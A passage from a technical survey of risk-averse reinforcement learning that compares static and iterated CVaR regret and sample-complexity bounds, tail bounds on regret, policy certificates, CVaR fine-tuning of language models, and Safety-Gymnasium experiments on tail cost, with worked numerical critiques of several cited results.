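Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) apply the same approach to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. An episode consists of a prompt and the model's completion, and the return is a score from a learned reward model. Ordinary fine-tuning of this kind raises the average score, and a few prompts that draw out toxic text hardly affect that average. Training for CVaR concentrates on the lowest-scoring prompts. They tested this on changing sentiment and reducing toxicity, and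 report that their models avoided toxic output better while still performing well at the generation tasks.

In this setting, what falls in the worst fraction α depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. If 1% of training prompts are provocative and α = 0.05, at least four fifths of the tail comes from ordinary prompts, however badly the model handles the provocative ones. The tail also depends on the reward model's scores. If a harmful completion gets a high score, it never enters the tail, and a smaller α doesn't help.

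## What does it cost to apply CVaR at every step?

In iterated CVaR, the Bellman equation values an action at its reward plus the CVaR of the next state's value. Rewards here are between 0 and 1 per step, so values can reach H, the number of steps in an episode. A planner who knows the transition probabilities can solve the equation without tracking a budget. But an agent that can only learn by playing episodes may need a number of them that grows exponentially with H.

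### How the reweighting compounds

Under iterated CVaR, the adversary in the dual definition can multiply the probability of an event by up to 1/α at every step. With α = 0.1 and H = 10, it can make a sequence of ten events up to α^(−H) = 10¹⁰ times as likely. Chow and colleagues showed that under static CVaR the limit for the whole sequence is 1/α, which is 10 here. Most bounds for iterated CVaR contain α^(−(H−1)), or 10⁹ in this example, because the starting state is fixed and only nine transitions affect the rewards.

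The iterated objective is the average return under the worst transition probabilities that are, at every step, at most 1/α times the true ones. It is a special case of a robust MDP, in which the agent plans against the worst model in a given set. An adversary picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, so the Bellman equation needs no extra variable.

A chain of states shows how the compounding makes learning harder. Let α = 0.1 and H = 10. At each of the first eight steps, the agent moves along the chain with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it with a guaranteed return of 1. At the end of the chain, it chooses between two actions. The first gives a return of 0 with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.09, and both give 1 otherwise. Their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1. At every earlier step, the worst tenth of outcomes is moving to the next state of the chain,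 so the value of the whole episode is also 0 or 0.1, depending on the final action.

The agent reaches this choice once in 10⁸ episodes. Trying an action about a thousand times, enough to detect a gap of 0.1, takes 10¹¹ episodes, or three years at a thousand episodes per second. Under static CVaR the two actions differ by one part in a billion, so a learner could ignore the choice.

### Learning from episodes

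Du and colleagues designed ICVaR-RM to limit regret under the iterated objective. Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and solves the Bellman equation with them, adding to each action the bonus

(H/α) · √(L/n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the action in that state and L is a logarithmic factor. It caps the values at H and plays the action with the highest one.

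For average reward, an estimation error in some state adds to the regret in proportion to how often the agent visits that state. The proof for ICVaR-RM instead weights errors by a distorted visitation distribution, which is the distribution of states the agent would see if every transition went to the worst fraction α of next states. Suppose optimistic values V̄ are at least as high as the true values V. The adversary's best reweighting against V is also allowed against V̄, so CVaR(V̄) exceeds CVaR(V) by at most the average of V̄ − V under that reweighting. Applying this at every step bounds an episode's regret by the errors along its path, averaged over the distorted distribution. Under this distribution, the agent in the chain reaches the final choice in every episode.

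The counts, however, grow only with real visits. The proof therefore has to bound the ratio between the distorted and the real probability of a visit. This ratio is at most α^(−(H−1)). It is also at most 1/w, where w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state at any step. With high probability, the regret is therefore at most of order

min( 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) ) · (HS/α) · √(HAK),

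up to logarithms. At α = 0.1 and H = 10 the second term in the minimum is about 31,600. If every reachable state has a probability of at least 0.01, the first term is at most 10, and the exponential factor disappears.

Du and colleagues also prove that the factor is unavoidable in general. On some problems where w is below α^(H−1), every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AK/α^(H−1)). Where w is larger, they give a problem where regret is at least of order H√(AK/(αw)). This problem is also a chain, but the agent continues along it with a probability μ slightly above α. The next state still makes up the whole worst fraction α of outcomes, so the episode's value depends on a choice the agent rarely reaches. With ten states, ten steps and α = 0.1, the upper bound exceeds this second lower bound by a factor of about 100.

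Their other algorithm, ICVaR-BPI, looks for a single good policy. It tracks its own estimation error along the distorted transitions, and needs at most order

min( 1/w, 1/α^(H−1) ) · H³S²A/(α²ε²)

episodes. The lower bounds contain the same two factors. For ten states, five actions, ten steps, α = 0.1 and an accuracy of ε = 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the upper bound can be as high as 5×10¹⁶ episodes, against a lower bound of 5×10⁹.

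Du and colleagues tested ICVaR-RM on a layered problem with H = 5, S = 13, A = 5 and α = 0.05. Its regret over 10,000 episodes was much lower than that of EULER, which maximises average reward, and RSVI2, which optimises an exponential utility. The test favours ICVaR-RM because most actions lead to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal odds, while one gives 0.4 in 99.9% of cases. An algorithm that learns to maximise average reward chooses the gamble, so its iterated-CVaR regret keeps growing however well it learns. The theorem's regret bound is of little use for this experiment, because it is about 2×10⁷ even without constants and logarithms, while the regret cannot exceed 50,000. Du and colleagues also say that the results match the theory, but they report that regret rose with α, whereas the bound falls as α rises.

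### When only the worst path counts

If α is smaller than every positive transition probability, the worst fraction α of next states is the single worst state. CVaR then becomes a minimum, and the value of a policy is the lowest total reward it can receive. Du and colleagues call this limit Worst Path RL. The bounds for iterated CVaR are useless here because they go to infinity as α goes to 0. The problem is easier than those bounds imply, since the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, not how probable they are.

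Their algorithm, MaxWP, uses no bonus. It values each action by the worst next state seen so far and plays the action with the highest value. Every state it has seen is a real possibility, so its estimates can be too high but never too low, provided that untried actions start at the highest possible value. The learner tends to choose an overestimated action until it sees the missing bad state. If an action fails once in a thousand tries, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 tries is 5%. After the first failure, the learner always values the action correctly.

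This explains why regret can stay constant as K grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order H·ln(SA/δ) times the sum of 1/(υp) over all state-action pairs. For each pair, υ is the smallest positive probability, across policies, of trying that action in that state during an episode, and p is the probability of the least likely possible next state. A lower bound contains the same factor 1/(υp).

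Deciding when to stop is harder, because a state that hasn't appeared may be impossible or just rare. For this reason, Du and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a single good policy. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, solve it for a learner with a simulator when every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. About (SA/p_min)·(1 + ln(SA/δ)) samples are enough, or about 40,000 for ten states, five actions, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. This number doesn't depend on the accuracy ε, because it only matters whether the learner has seen the worst state.

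To choose that number of samples, the learner must know p_min or a lower bound on it. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that no algorithm has a finite sample guarantee without such a bound. The proof compares an action that always succeeds with one that succeeds with probability q. The second action succeeds N times in a row with probability q^N, so a learner that must be right with probability 95% in both cases needs more than ln(10)/ln(1/q) samples. This is 2.3 million samples if the second action fails once in a million tries, and the number grows without limit as q approaches 1.

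### Large state spaces and human comparisons

*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaces the number of states with the dimension d of a model. In its linear setting, the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is the inner product of a known vector φ(s′, s, a) and an unknown vector θ of length d. Each step has its own θ.

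CVaR isn't linear in the transition probabilities, but the average shortfall below a fixed threshold is. Their algorithm, ICVaR-L, therefore places a grid of thresholds over the possible values and estimates θ by regression on observed shortfalls. After each step it adds the observation for the threshold at which it is least certain, so that it eventually learns about all of them. The regret is at most of order

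√( α^(−(H+1)) · (d²H⁴ + dH⁶) · K ),

and some problems force a regret of at least order d√(α^(−(H−1))K). The number of states has gone, but the exponential factor has not. The two bounds agree in K and in the leading power of d, and differ by a factor of 1/α and powers of H. At α = 0.1, H = 10 and d = 10, the upper bound first drops below the largest possible regret after about 10¹⁶ episodes.

Chen and colleagues describe ICVaR-L as computationally efficient, but their theorem sets a grid spacing that shrinks like α^((H−3)/2). For a million episodes at these settings, the grid has about 300,000 thresholds for ten steps and 3×10¹⁰ for twenty. Such a fine grid seems unnecessary. Raising the value of every next state by the same amount raises the CVaR by exactly that amount, so grid errors add over the steps rather than multiply.

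For general model classes, the ICVaR-G algorithm keeps the set of transition models that are consistent with the data and plays the policy with the highest iterated CVaR under any model in the set. Its regret is of order √(α^(−(H+1))·D_P·H⁴K), where D_P is the Eluder dimension multiplied by the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the class.

A third algorithm, ICVaR-HF, covers the case where the learner never sees a reward. After each episode, a person compares it with a fixed reference episode and says which is better. The probability of preferring one episode is a known increasing function of the difference between their total rewards. The learner fits reward functions to these answers by maximum likelihood and plans with the most optimistic one that remains plausible. The regret is of order

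√( H³α^(−(H+1))K ) · ( √(H·D_P) + √(D_R/m) ),

where D_R measures the complexity of the reward class and m is the smallest slope of the preference function. The term with D_R is the price of learning rewards from comparisons.

The value of 1/√m can be large. If the preference function is the usual logistic curve and total rewards range from 0 to 10, its slope falls to about 4.5×10⁻⁵ at the largest reward differences, so 1/√m is about 148. When one episode is far better than the other, people almost always prefer it, so their answers reveal little about how much better it is.

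### With a simulator

The exponential factor comes from having to reach rare states, and a simulator removes this factor. In the chain, a learner with a simulator can sample the final choice directly, so it needs about a thousand samples per action instead of 10¹¹ episodes.

Deng and colleagues study the version with discounting, where an episode never ends and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size. The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) plays the role of H, and values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Their learner draws the same number N of next states for every state and action, and solves the Bellman equation in the estimated model. They bound the error of one estimated CVaR by order 1/(α(1−γ)√N). If every next value is off by at most some amount, the CVaR is off by at most the same amount, so the errors of successive steps add up to at most 1/(1−γ) times the one-step error. The total number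 of samples is then at most of order

SA / ((1−γ)⁴α²ε²).

When α is at least γ, they improve this to SA/((1−γ)³ε²), the best possible rate for average reward. The adversary can move at most a fraction 1 − α of the probability at each step. Here that fraction is no more than 1 − γ, so the adversary interferes at most about once per effective horizon on average, and the problem is close to the risk-neutral one.

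Their lower bound is

(1−γα)·SA / ((1−γ)⁴αε²).

The lower bound matches the upper bound when α is a constant below 1 or is at least γ. For small α, the two differ by a factor of 1/α. In May 2026, Mortensen and Talebi claimed to settle the dependence on α with a lower bound of SA/((1−γ)²α²ε²), which follows from a theorem on optimised certainty equivalents, the family of objectives that includes CVaR. Their upper bound, SA/((1−γ)⁶α²ε²), is weaker than Deng and colleagues'.

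As stated, Deng and colleagues' lower bound is larger for long horizons, and Mortensen and Talebi's is larger when α is below about (1−γ)². The table compares them at γ = 0.9, in units of SA/ε² and without constants or logarithms.

| Tail level α | Upper bound, Deng and colleagues | Lower bound, Deng and colleagues | Lower bound claimed by Mortensen and Talebi | Samples for optimal values, with the sharper CVaR error |
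|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁶ | 9×10⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |
| 0.01 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 0.001 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 10⁷ |

The last column suggests that the newer lower bound is wrong for small α. For any bounded distribution, the error of the empirical CVaR is of order 1/√(αN), not 1/(α√N). The optimal values V* don't depend on the samples, so this error bound applies to them at every state and action. Adding up the errors over the effective horizon as before shows that order SA/((1−γ)⁴αε²) samples are enough to estimate all optimal values to within ε. Mortensen and Talebi state their lower bound for this task too, and at α = 0.001 it is ten times higher than what suffices. The conflict grows without limit as α shrinks, so constants that don't depend on α can't resolve it.

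The likely source is the variance term. Their formula multiplies 1/((1−γ)²α²) by 1 − α², which is close to 1 for small α. But in the hard two-outcome problem, the failure probability has to be near α, so its variance is only about α(1−α). Replacing 1 − α² with α(1−α) would give a bound of (1−α)SA/((1−γ)²αε²), which is never above Deng and colleagues' bound.

The same argument improves the upper bound for policies. A lemma of Mortensen and Talebi shows that a policy that acts greedily on estimated values loses at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the error of the estimates. It therefore takes on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁶αε²) samples to find a good policy, which is fewer than in Deng and colleagues' bound when α is below (1−γ)².

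### Protection at each step or a statement about the total

Besides being time-consistent, a plan made under iterated CVaR tolerates model errors that recur at every step, which static CVaR may not cover. Suppose a failure is twice as likely in reality as in the simulator at each of ten steps. Ten failures in a row are then 1,024 times as likely in reality. The iterated CVaR at α = 0.5, computed in the simulator, is still a lower bound on the real average return because it allows for a doubling at each step, whereas static CVaR at the same α allows for only one doubling over the whole episode.

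The protection makes ordinary outcomes worse. Du and colleagues compare static and iterated CVaR using two medical treatments, each with two stages, at α = 0.05, where death costs 1 and a full cure costs 0. Each stage goes badly with probability 5% under the first treatment and 1% under the second. A patient dies if both stages go badly. One bad stage costs 0.4 under the first treatment and 0.5 under the second. They calculate static CVaR costs of 0.43 for the first treatment and 0.501 for the second, so static CVaR favours the first. They calculate iterated CVaR costs of 1 and 0.2, so iterated CVaR favours the second.

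The figure of 0.501 is a mistake. The second treatment fully cures 98% of patients, so most of the worst 5% have a cost of 0. The static cost is 0.2, and the second treatment is optimal under both objectives.

The example works if the second treatment leaves every survivor with a cost of 0.5. Its static cost is then 0.501 and its iterated cost 0.52, so static CVaR chooses the first treatment and iterated CVaR the second. The first treatment cures 90% of patients and kills one in 400, while the second cures nobody and kills one in 10,000. Iterated CVaR gives the first treatment a cost of 1, the same as certain death, which is hard to defend as a description of its risk. A designer who wants fewer deaths could also get the second treatment from static CVaR by lowering α to 0.01. The sharp static regret bound grows only as 1/√α, so the increase from lowering α doesn't compound with the number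 of steps.

A good iterated CVaR does not guarantee a good static one either. Suppose an episode is lost at the first step with probability 0.4 and, if not, at the second step with probability 1/6. The return is then 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise, so the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, while the iterated CVaR is 0.13. They differ because the static adversary can raise the probability of the second failure from 1/6 to 1, while the iterated one can at most double it. In general, the iterated value lies between the static CVaR at level α^(H−1) and the average return, which is a very wide range for long episodes.

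The iterated criterion therefore fits best where one bad step can't be recovered from later, where model errors recur at every step, and where a simulator can supply the samples. If the concern is how bad the total can be, static CVaR at a smaller α measures that directly, and an agent that learns only from its own episodes can learn to optimise it without exponentially many episodes.

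## How bad can the learning period itself be?

Wang and colleagues write that an algorithm with low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration". Low regret limits the harm done during learning, but the limit can be very loose. Regret is the sum, over episodes, of the gap between the best policy's CVaR and that of the policy played, so a learner whose regret is at most R can play a policy whose CVaR is worse than the best by g in up to R/g episodes.

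For example, suppose α = 0.01, arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm 2 gives 0 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. Arm 2 has a CVaR of 0, which is 0.5 below arm 1's. With δ = 0.05, the regret bound for Bernstein-UCB after a hundred million rounds is about 14 million, which allows 28 million pulls of arm 2 and so about 280,000 zeros. For episodes with several steps, the best of CVaR-UCBVI's regret bounds for the ten-state problem exceeds the number of episodes, K, until K reaches 8×10¹¹. Until then, it allows the worst policy in every episode.

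Actual learners do better than these bounds, but no learner that performs well on every bandit can avoid failures. Baudry and colleagues' lower bound for fixed problems implies about 71 failures from arm 2 in a million rounds. The figure is about 67 when α and arm 2's failure rate are both 0.1, and about 71 when both are 0.001. The number of failures hardly depends on α because the learner can only estimate an arm's failure rate by observing failures.

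Optimism adds to this number. Bernstein-UCB and CVaR-UCB favour an arm whose tail they have not measured well. Over the million rounds, they get about 170 and nearly 5,700 zeros. Bernstein-UCB would pull an arm that always gives 0 about as often as arm 2, because its bonus depends only on the number of pulls. After a thousand zeros in a row, the bonus is still 3.6, although no CVaR exceeds 1. CVaR-UCB would drop that arm after about fifteen pulls.

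A learner needs prior knowledge about the arms to rule out bad pulls completely, because without it nothing distinguishes a safe arm from a dangerous one before the first pull.

### Bad returns and bad runs

The CVaR regret compares policies by their worst returns. The CVaR of the total regret is instead the average regret over the fraction α of runs with the highest regret, if we repeat the whole learning process many times. Suppose the regret is 1,000 in 99% of runs and 500,000 in the rest. The average is about 6,000, but the CVaR at α = 1% is 500,000. This measure also applies to a learner that tries to maximise average reward and ignores the tail of the returns.

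Tan and Weng (2023), in *CVaR-Regret Bounds for Multi-armed Bandits*, study the CVaR of the regret, which they call "CVaR-regret", rather than a sum of CVaR gaps. They tune several standard bandit algorithms, including UCB, and prove bounds that match the known results for expected regret and are optimal or nearly optimal, up to constants. For bandits whose rewards don't come from fixed distributions, they find that implicit exploration trades off the variability of the regret against its average.

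Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, do the same for MDPs. They write α for the fraction of runs outside the tail, which is one minus the α used here. The MDP is drawn from a prior distribution, so the worst runs can result from an unlucky draw of the MDP as well as from unlucky episodes. Their bounds hold for the prior that is worst for the learner. Each step gives a known reward between 0 and 1, so returns can reach H.

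The leading term of their upper bound is

30H·√(SAK)·L, with L = ln(5H³SAK²/α).

For α below 1/4 and large enough K, their lower bound is

(H − 1)/(2√6) · √( AK·ln(1/(4α)) ).

As α shrinks, the upper bound grows as ln(1/α) and the lower bound as √ln(1/α), both much more slowly than the factor 1/√α in the minimax CVaR regret.

| α | √ln(1/(4α)) | ln(1/α) | 1/√α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
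| 0.01 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 0.000001 | 3.5 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

### Why the worst runs cost only a logarithm

A smaller α makes the relevant data rarer when α refers to returns, but when it refers to runs, every episode helps the learner estimate the average return, whatever α is. Those estimates can still be badly wrong, but the probability that they miss by more than a given amount falls exponentially as that amount grows.

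Bongole and colleagues' upper bound uses an existing guarantee for UCBVI-BF, a version of UCBVI with bonuses based on observed variances. Its regret exceeds a threshold B with probability at most δ, and even then it can't exceed KH. The average regret in the worst fraction α of runs is therefore at most

B + KHδ/α.

Setting δ = α/(KH) makes the last term equal to 1. The threshold B depends on δ only through ln(1/δ), so making α ten times smaller adds just 2.3 to L. But the other constants are large. With three states, five actions, ten steps and α = 0.01, the full bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 4.6 billion episodes.

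The proof of the lower bound uses an MDP with three states in which only the first action matters. One action leads to a rewarding state with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others do so with probability 1/2. Under the prior, the better action is random. In a run where the learner chooses the better action at most half the time, the regret is at least (H − 1)εK/2.

If all the actions were equally good, such runs would make up at least half of all runs, because the learner could not identify the chosen action. When one action is better, the learner gets only limited evidence of it, so the probability of such a run is still at least ¼·exp(−6Kε²/A). Setting this bound equal to α gives the largest ε for which such runs fill the tail. Both this ε and the regret grow as √ln(1/α).

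The same conversion works for a learner that optimises the CVaR of the return. If Bernstein-UCB plays two arms for K = 100 million rounds with α = 0.01 for the returns, setting δ to 0.01/K bounds its average CVaR regret over the worst 1% of runs by 30% of K. The bound that holds with 95% probability is 14% of K. The leading term scales with 1/√α, where α is the tail level of the returns, but the tail level of the runs adds only a logarithmic factor.

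### An unlucky start

This conversion requires a guarantee at a very small δ. An algorithm tuned for the lowest possible expected regret on every fixed problem doesn't have one. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that if such an algorithm maximises average reward and the rewards are, for example, normally distributed, then

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x up to a constant fraction of K, where ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1. Expected regret of order ln K doesn't allow a heavier tail, because by Markov's inequality the probability of a regret above cK is at most of order (ln K)/K.

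The large regrets come from runs in which the best arm gives poor rewards at the start. The learner mistakes it for a poor arm and pulls it only about ln K times, too few to correct the error. The probability of ln K misleading rewards falls exponentially in ln K, so it is a negative power of K. A poor arm that looks good is much less dangerous because the learner keeps pulling it, and the error lasts only if the rewards stay misleadingly high for a number of pulls proportional to K.

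Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Over K rounds, the learner abandons an arm if its first pulls, about (ln K)/ln 2 of them, all pay 0. For a million rounds, that is about 20 pulls, and the better arm starts with 20 zeros with probability 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. For K rounds, the probability is about K^(−1.32), where 1.32 is ln 0.4/ln 0.5. The tail is lighter than for normal rewards, but Fan and Glynn show that the exponent approaches −1 as the arms become more alike.

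The same argument applies to M-CVTS, the Thompson sampling algorithm that meets the lower bound for CVaR. Suppose α = 0.01 and the two arms fail with probability 0.005 and 0.0075, so their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.25. The learner then plays the worse arm most of the time with probability at least about K^(−1.08). With α = 0.1 and failure rates ten times as high, the exponent is −1.16, and with α = 1 and failure rates of 0.5 and 0.75, it is −2.4. Regret therefore has a heavier tail on these problems when α is smaller. At α = 0.01, about three zeros at the start are enough to make the learner play the worse arm for most of a million rounds. Such a start is so rare that a few hundred simulated runs would almost certainly not include one.

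For normal rewards, the variance of the regret grows roughly in proportion to K or faster, so its standard deviation grows roughly like √K or faster, while its mean grows like ln K. Mistaken assumptions make the tail even heavier. If rewards are normal and the algorithm assumes a variance of 1 when the best arm's variance is 2, the probability of a bad run is about K^(−1/2) instead of K^(−1), and the expected regret grows roughly like √K or faster.

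### Exploring for longer

A simple fix is to explore more. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying the exploration in a UCB algorithm by 1 + b changes the tail exponent of the regret distribution from −1 to −(1 + b). But the regret in a typical run rises by the same factor, and the tail remains a power law.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning*, prove that a larger change is necessary to get rid of the power law. If an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than every power of K on each fixed problem, then the probability of a regret proportional to K can't fall as fast as exp(−K^β) for any β > 0. An algorithm can, however, combine such a light tail with a near-optimal worst-case expected regret. They replace the usual bonus σ√(η ln K/n) by

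σ√(ηK ln K)/n,

where n is the number of pulls, η is a tuning parameter and σ measures the noise.

The new bonus is larger by a factor of √(K/n), so it starts very large but shrinks faster. The learner pulls every arm on the order of √K times before it can abandon any, and a good arm is very unlikely to look bad for that long. For two arms, the expected regret is at most of order √(K ln K) on every problem, and the probability of a regret proportional to K falls as exp(−c√K) for some constant c. No algorithm with near-√K worst-case regret can make this probability decay at a faster rate.

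The new bonus increases regret in ordinary runs. With a million rounds, rewards between 0 and 1 (σ = 1/2), η = 4 and a gap of 0.1, the usual bonus leads to about 1,300 pulls of the worse arm and a regret of 130, while the new bonus leads to about 36,000 pulls and a regret of 3,600. Whether the new bonus is worthwhile depends on how much worse a ruinous run is than a mediocre one.

### Bounds on the whole distribution

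A guarantee at a single δ doesn't bound the regret in the remaining runs, and lowering δ usually means changing the bonus. *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Oh, 2026) proves bounds that hold for every δ with the same algorithm. For bandits, the bonus is c/n. With c = σ√(K/A), the regret is at most of order σ√(AK)·ln(1/δ) for small δ, and its expectation is of order σ√(AK). This confirms a conjecture from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook.

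The usual estimation error after n pulls is σ√(2 ln(4/δ)/n), which is larger than c/n once n is large, so the learner is no longer always optimistic. But a geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean, which gives

σ√( 2 ln(4/δ)/n ) ≤ c/n + σ² ln(4/δ)/(2c).

The best arm's index therefore falls below its true value by at most the last term, which doesn't depend on n. Over K rounds, this adds at most an amount proportional to K·ln(1/δ)/c to the regret, and the bonuses add an amount proportional to Ac. So a larger c protects against bad runs but raises the expected regret.

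Averaging their bound over all δ below α bounds the CVaR of the regret by

σ√(AK)·( ln(4/α) + 2.5 ),

plus the sum of the arms' gaps. For two arms, a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the worst 1% of runs have an average regret of at most about 6,000, and the worst 0.1% at most about 7,600. If the designer fixes α = 0.001 in advance and chooses c to suit it, the bound falls from 7,600 to 5,300, while the bound on expected regret rises from 2,700 to 3,300. The bound for a fixed α grows only as √ln(1/α), like Bongole and colleagues' lower bound.

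The gap between ln(1/α) and √ln(1/α) has been left open for MDPs, but Lee and Oh's general theorem for MDPs seems to close it. When its bonus is set for a particular δ, the leading term is of order H√(SAK·ln(1/δ)), up to logarithms in the other quantities. Putting this into Bongole and colleagues' conversion gives an upper bound that grows as √ln(1/α).

*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) had earlier bounded P(regret > x) for MDPs at every x above a threshold. It uses a UCBVI-type algorithm whose squared bonus contains a term that grows as K^a, where a is a tuning parameter between 0 and 1 (α in the paper). The tail at first falls like that of a normal distribution, then more slowly. Raising a extends the normal-like range but also raises the bound on expected regret, which is of order H³SA(S + K^a)/g, where g is the smallest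 gap between the best action and any worse one.

Their tail bound is useful only for regret above a baseline. For ten states, five actions, ten steps and g = 0.1, this baseline is at least 2.2×10⁸, more than the largest possible regret over 20 million episodes. Lee and Oh consider the bound loose, particularly because it grows as fast as H⁶ in the number of steps H. Their own bound for MDPs has a leading term of order H√(SAK)·ln(1/δ) up to logarithms, holds for every δ, and requires no gap.

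Lee and Oh also try to get low regret on fixed problems by using the smaller of two bonuses, c/n and one of the usual form. The expected regret is then near-optimal in the worst case and logarithmic in K on a fixed MDP, but the bound for the unluckiest fraction δ of runs grows as a power of 1/δ. This agrees with Simchi-Levi and colleagues' result that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on every fixed problem cannot have light-tailed regret.

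## What do these guarantees certify about a trained agent?

Regret and sample-complexity theorems bound how far a policy's CVaR can fall below the best available CVaR. People who deploy an agent usually want to know other things, such as whether its CVaR exceeds a fixed number or whether its failure rate is below some p. A lower bound on a policy's CVaR that holds with a stated confidence is a certificate.

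A guarantee that a policy has near-optimal CVaR may not be useful. Suppose α = 0.01, and an unpreventable equipment fault ruins 2% of episodes, which then return 0, the lowest possible return. The worst 1% of episodes all return 0 under every policy, so the best CVaR is 0. A policy that ruins every episode also has a CVaR of 0, so a learner could play it forever without any CVaR regret.

A certificate does limit the failure rate. If a failed episode returns 0 and no episode returns more than 1, a policy that fails with probability p, for p up to α, has a CVaR of at most 1 − p/α. A CVaR of at least 0.9 at α = 0.01 therefore means a failure rate of at most 0.001. A low failure rate alone doesn't guarantee a high CVaR, because the remaining episodes may have low returns. If they all return at least m, the CVaR is at least m(1 − p/α).

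The same arithmetic converts the accuracy ε into a failure rate. Failing with probability p worsens CVaR by up to p/α, so a learner that stops within ε of the best CVaR may output a policy whose failure probability is αε higher than the best policy's. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is one extra failure per thousand episodes.

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a learning algorithm announce two bounds before every episode, one on how far the next policy is from optimal and one on its return, so that people can intervene if either is unsatisfactory. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a certificate as a bound on the distance from optimal alone, and recommends deploying a policy once this bound falls below a tolerance. In the equipment fault example, a CVaR version of that rule would approve the policy that ruins every episode.

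### What a high average guarantees

A guarantee about the average return can imply one about the tail. Setting b = 1 in the threshold formula gives a value that CVaR can't fall below, which for returns between 0 and 1 means

1 − CVaR ≤ (1 − mean)/α.

A mean of 0.999 therefore ensures a CVaR of at least 0.9 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.001 it ensures only that the CVaR is at least 0, which is true of every policy. The inequality can't be improved, because a return that is 0 with probability 0.001 and 1 otherwise has exactly these CVaRs.

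To ensure a CVaR of 0.9 this way, the mean must be at least 1 − 0.1α, which is 0.99 at α = 0.1 and 0.9999 at α = 0.001. A theorem for average reward is therefore useful for the tail only if the best policy almost never loses anything. If the best mean is 0.95, even a learner that finds the best policy exactly has no CVaR guarantee at α = 0.05 or below, because that policy might always return 0.95, or it might return 0 in one episode out of twenty and 1 in the rest.

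The inequality also applies to costs. If an episode's cost is never negative, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at most ten times the overall average.

### Simulated robots with a cost budget

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (October 2026) measured the tail behaviour of agents trained by standard methods. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks in which each step can add a cost as well as a reward. In the navigation tasks, the robot incurs cost for safety violations such as entering hazards. In the locomotion tasks, a robot runs and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25 per episode. They call a policy tail-safe if its worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of at most 25.

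They first tested five algorithms that try to keep the average cost within the budget. The three Lagrangian algorithms penalise cost and increase the penalty while the average is too high, and CPO and FOCOPS build the budget into each policy update. They ran each final policy for 100 new episodes. The table gives the results for the PointGoal1 task, averaged over three or four training runs.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
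|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the budget, and its return was very low. On two other navigation tasks, average costs ranged from 51 to 87 and tail costs from 246 to 455. The paper's title therefore describes only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task in this part of the study, since the other eight were unsafe on average as well as in the tail.

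Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints in 38 navigation training runs. Some agents pursued reward only in states from which they expected to stay safe, and some tracked how much of the cost budget remained. Others had a penalty on cost set by the worst recent episodes, or predicted the whole distribution of future cost and were penalised for its upper part. On PointGoal1, none of the 17 policies that Tetteh and Fleming measured was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130.

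The paper's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, explores optimistically and penalises predicted tail cost. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of four locomotion tasks, but on none of the four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, its policies had no cost and an average return of 2,868, while SAC-Lagrangian had a tail cost of 597. But a version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost instead of tail cost was also tail-safe on the two tasks where it was tested. On one of them, Hopper, it had a higher return than the tail-cost version, 1,246 against 877. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both tasks, in single runs, when it was trained with a budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25. So a stricter limit on average cost was enough on these two tasks. This can work because, by the cost inequality, an average cost of 2.5 guarantees a tail cost of at most 25.

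Tetteh and Fleming report that the tail cost on PointPush1, a navigation task, was 10.2 times the average. The tail cost is the average of the worst ten episodes out of 100, so it cannot be more than ten times the overall average. The figure comes from dividing 204 by an average already rounded to 20. The true ratio must be almost exactly 10, which means that nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Judged by its average cost alone, the policy would have appeared to be within its budget.

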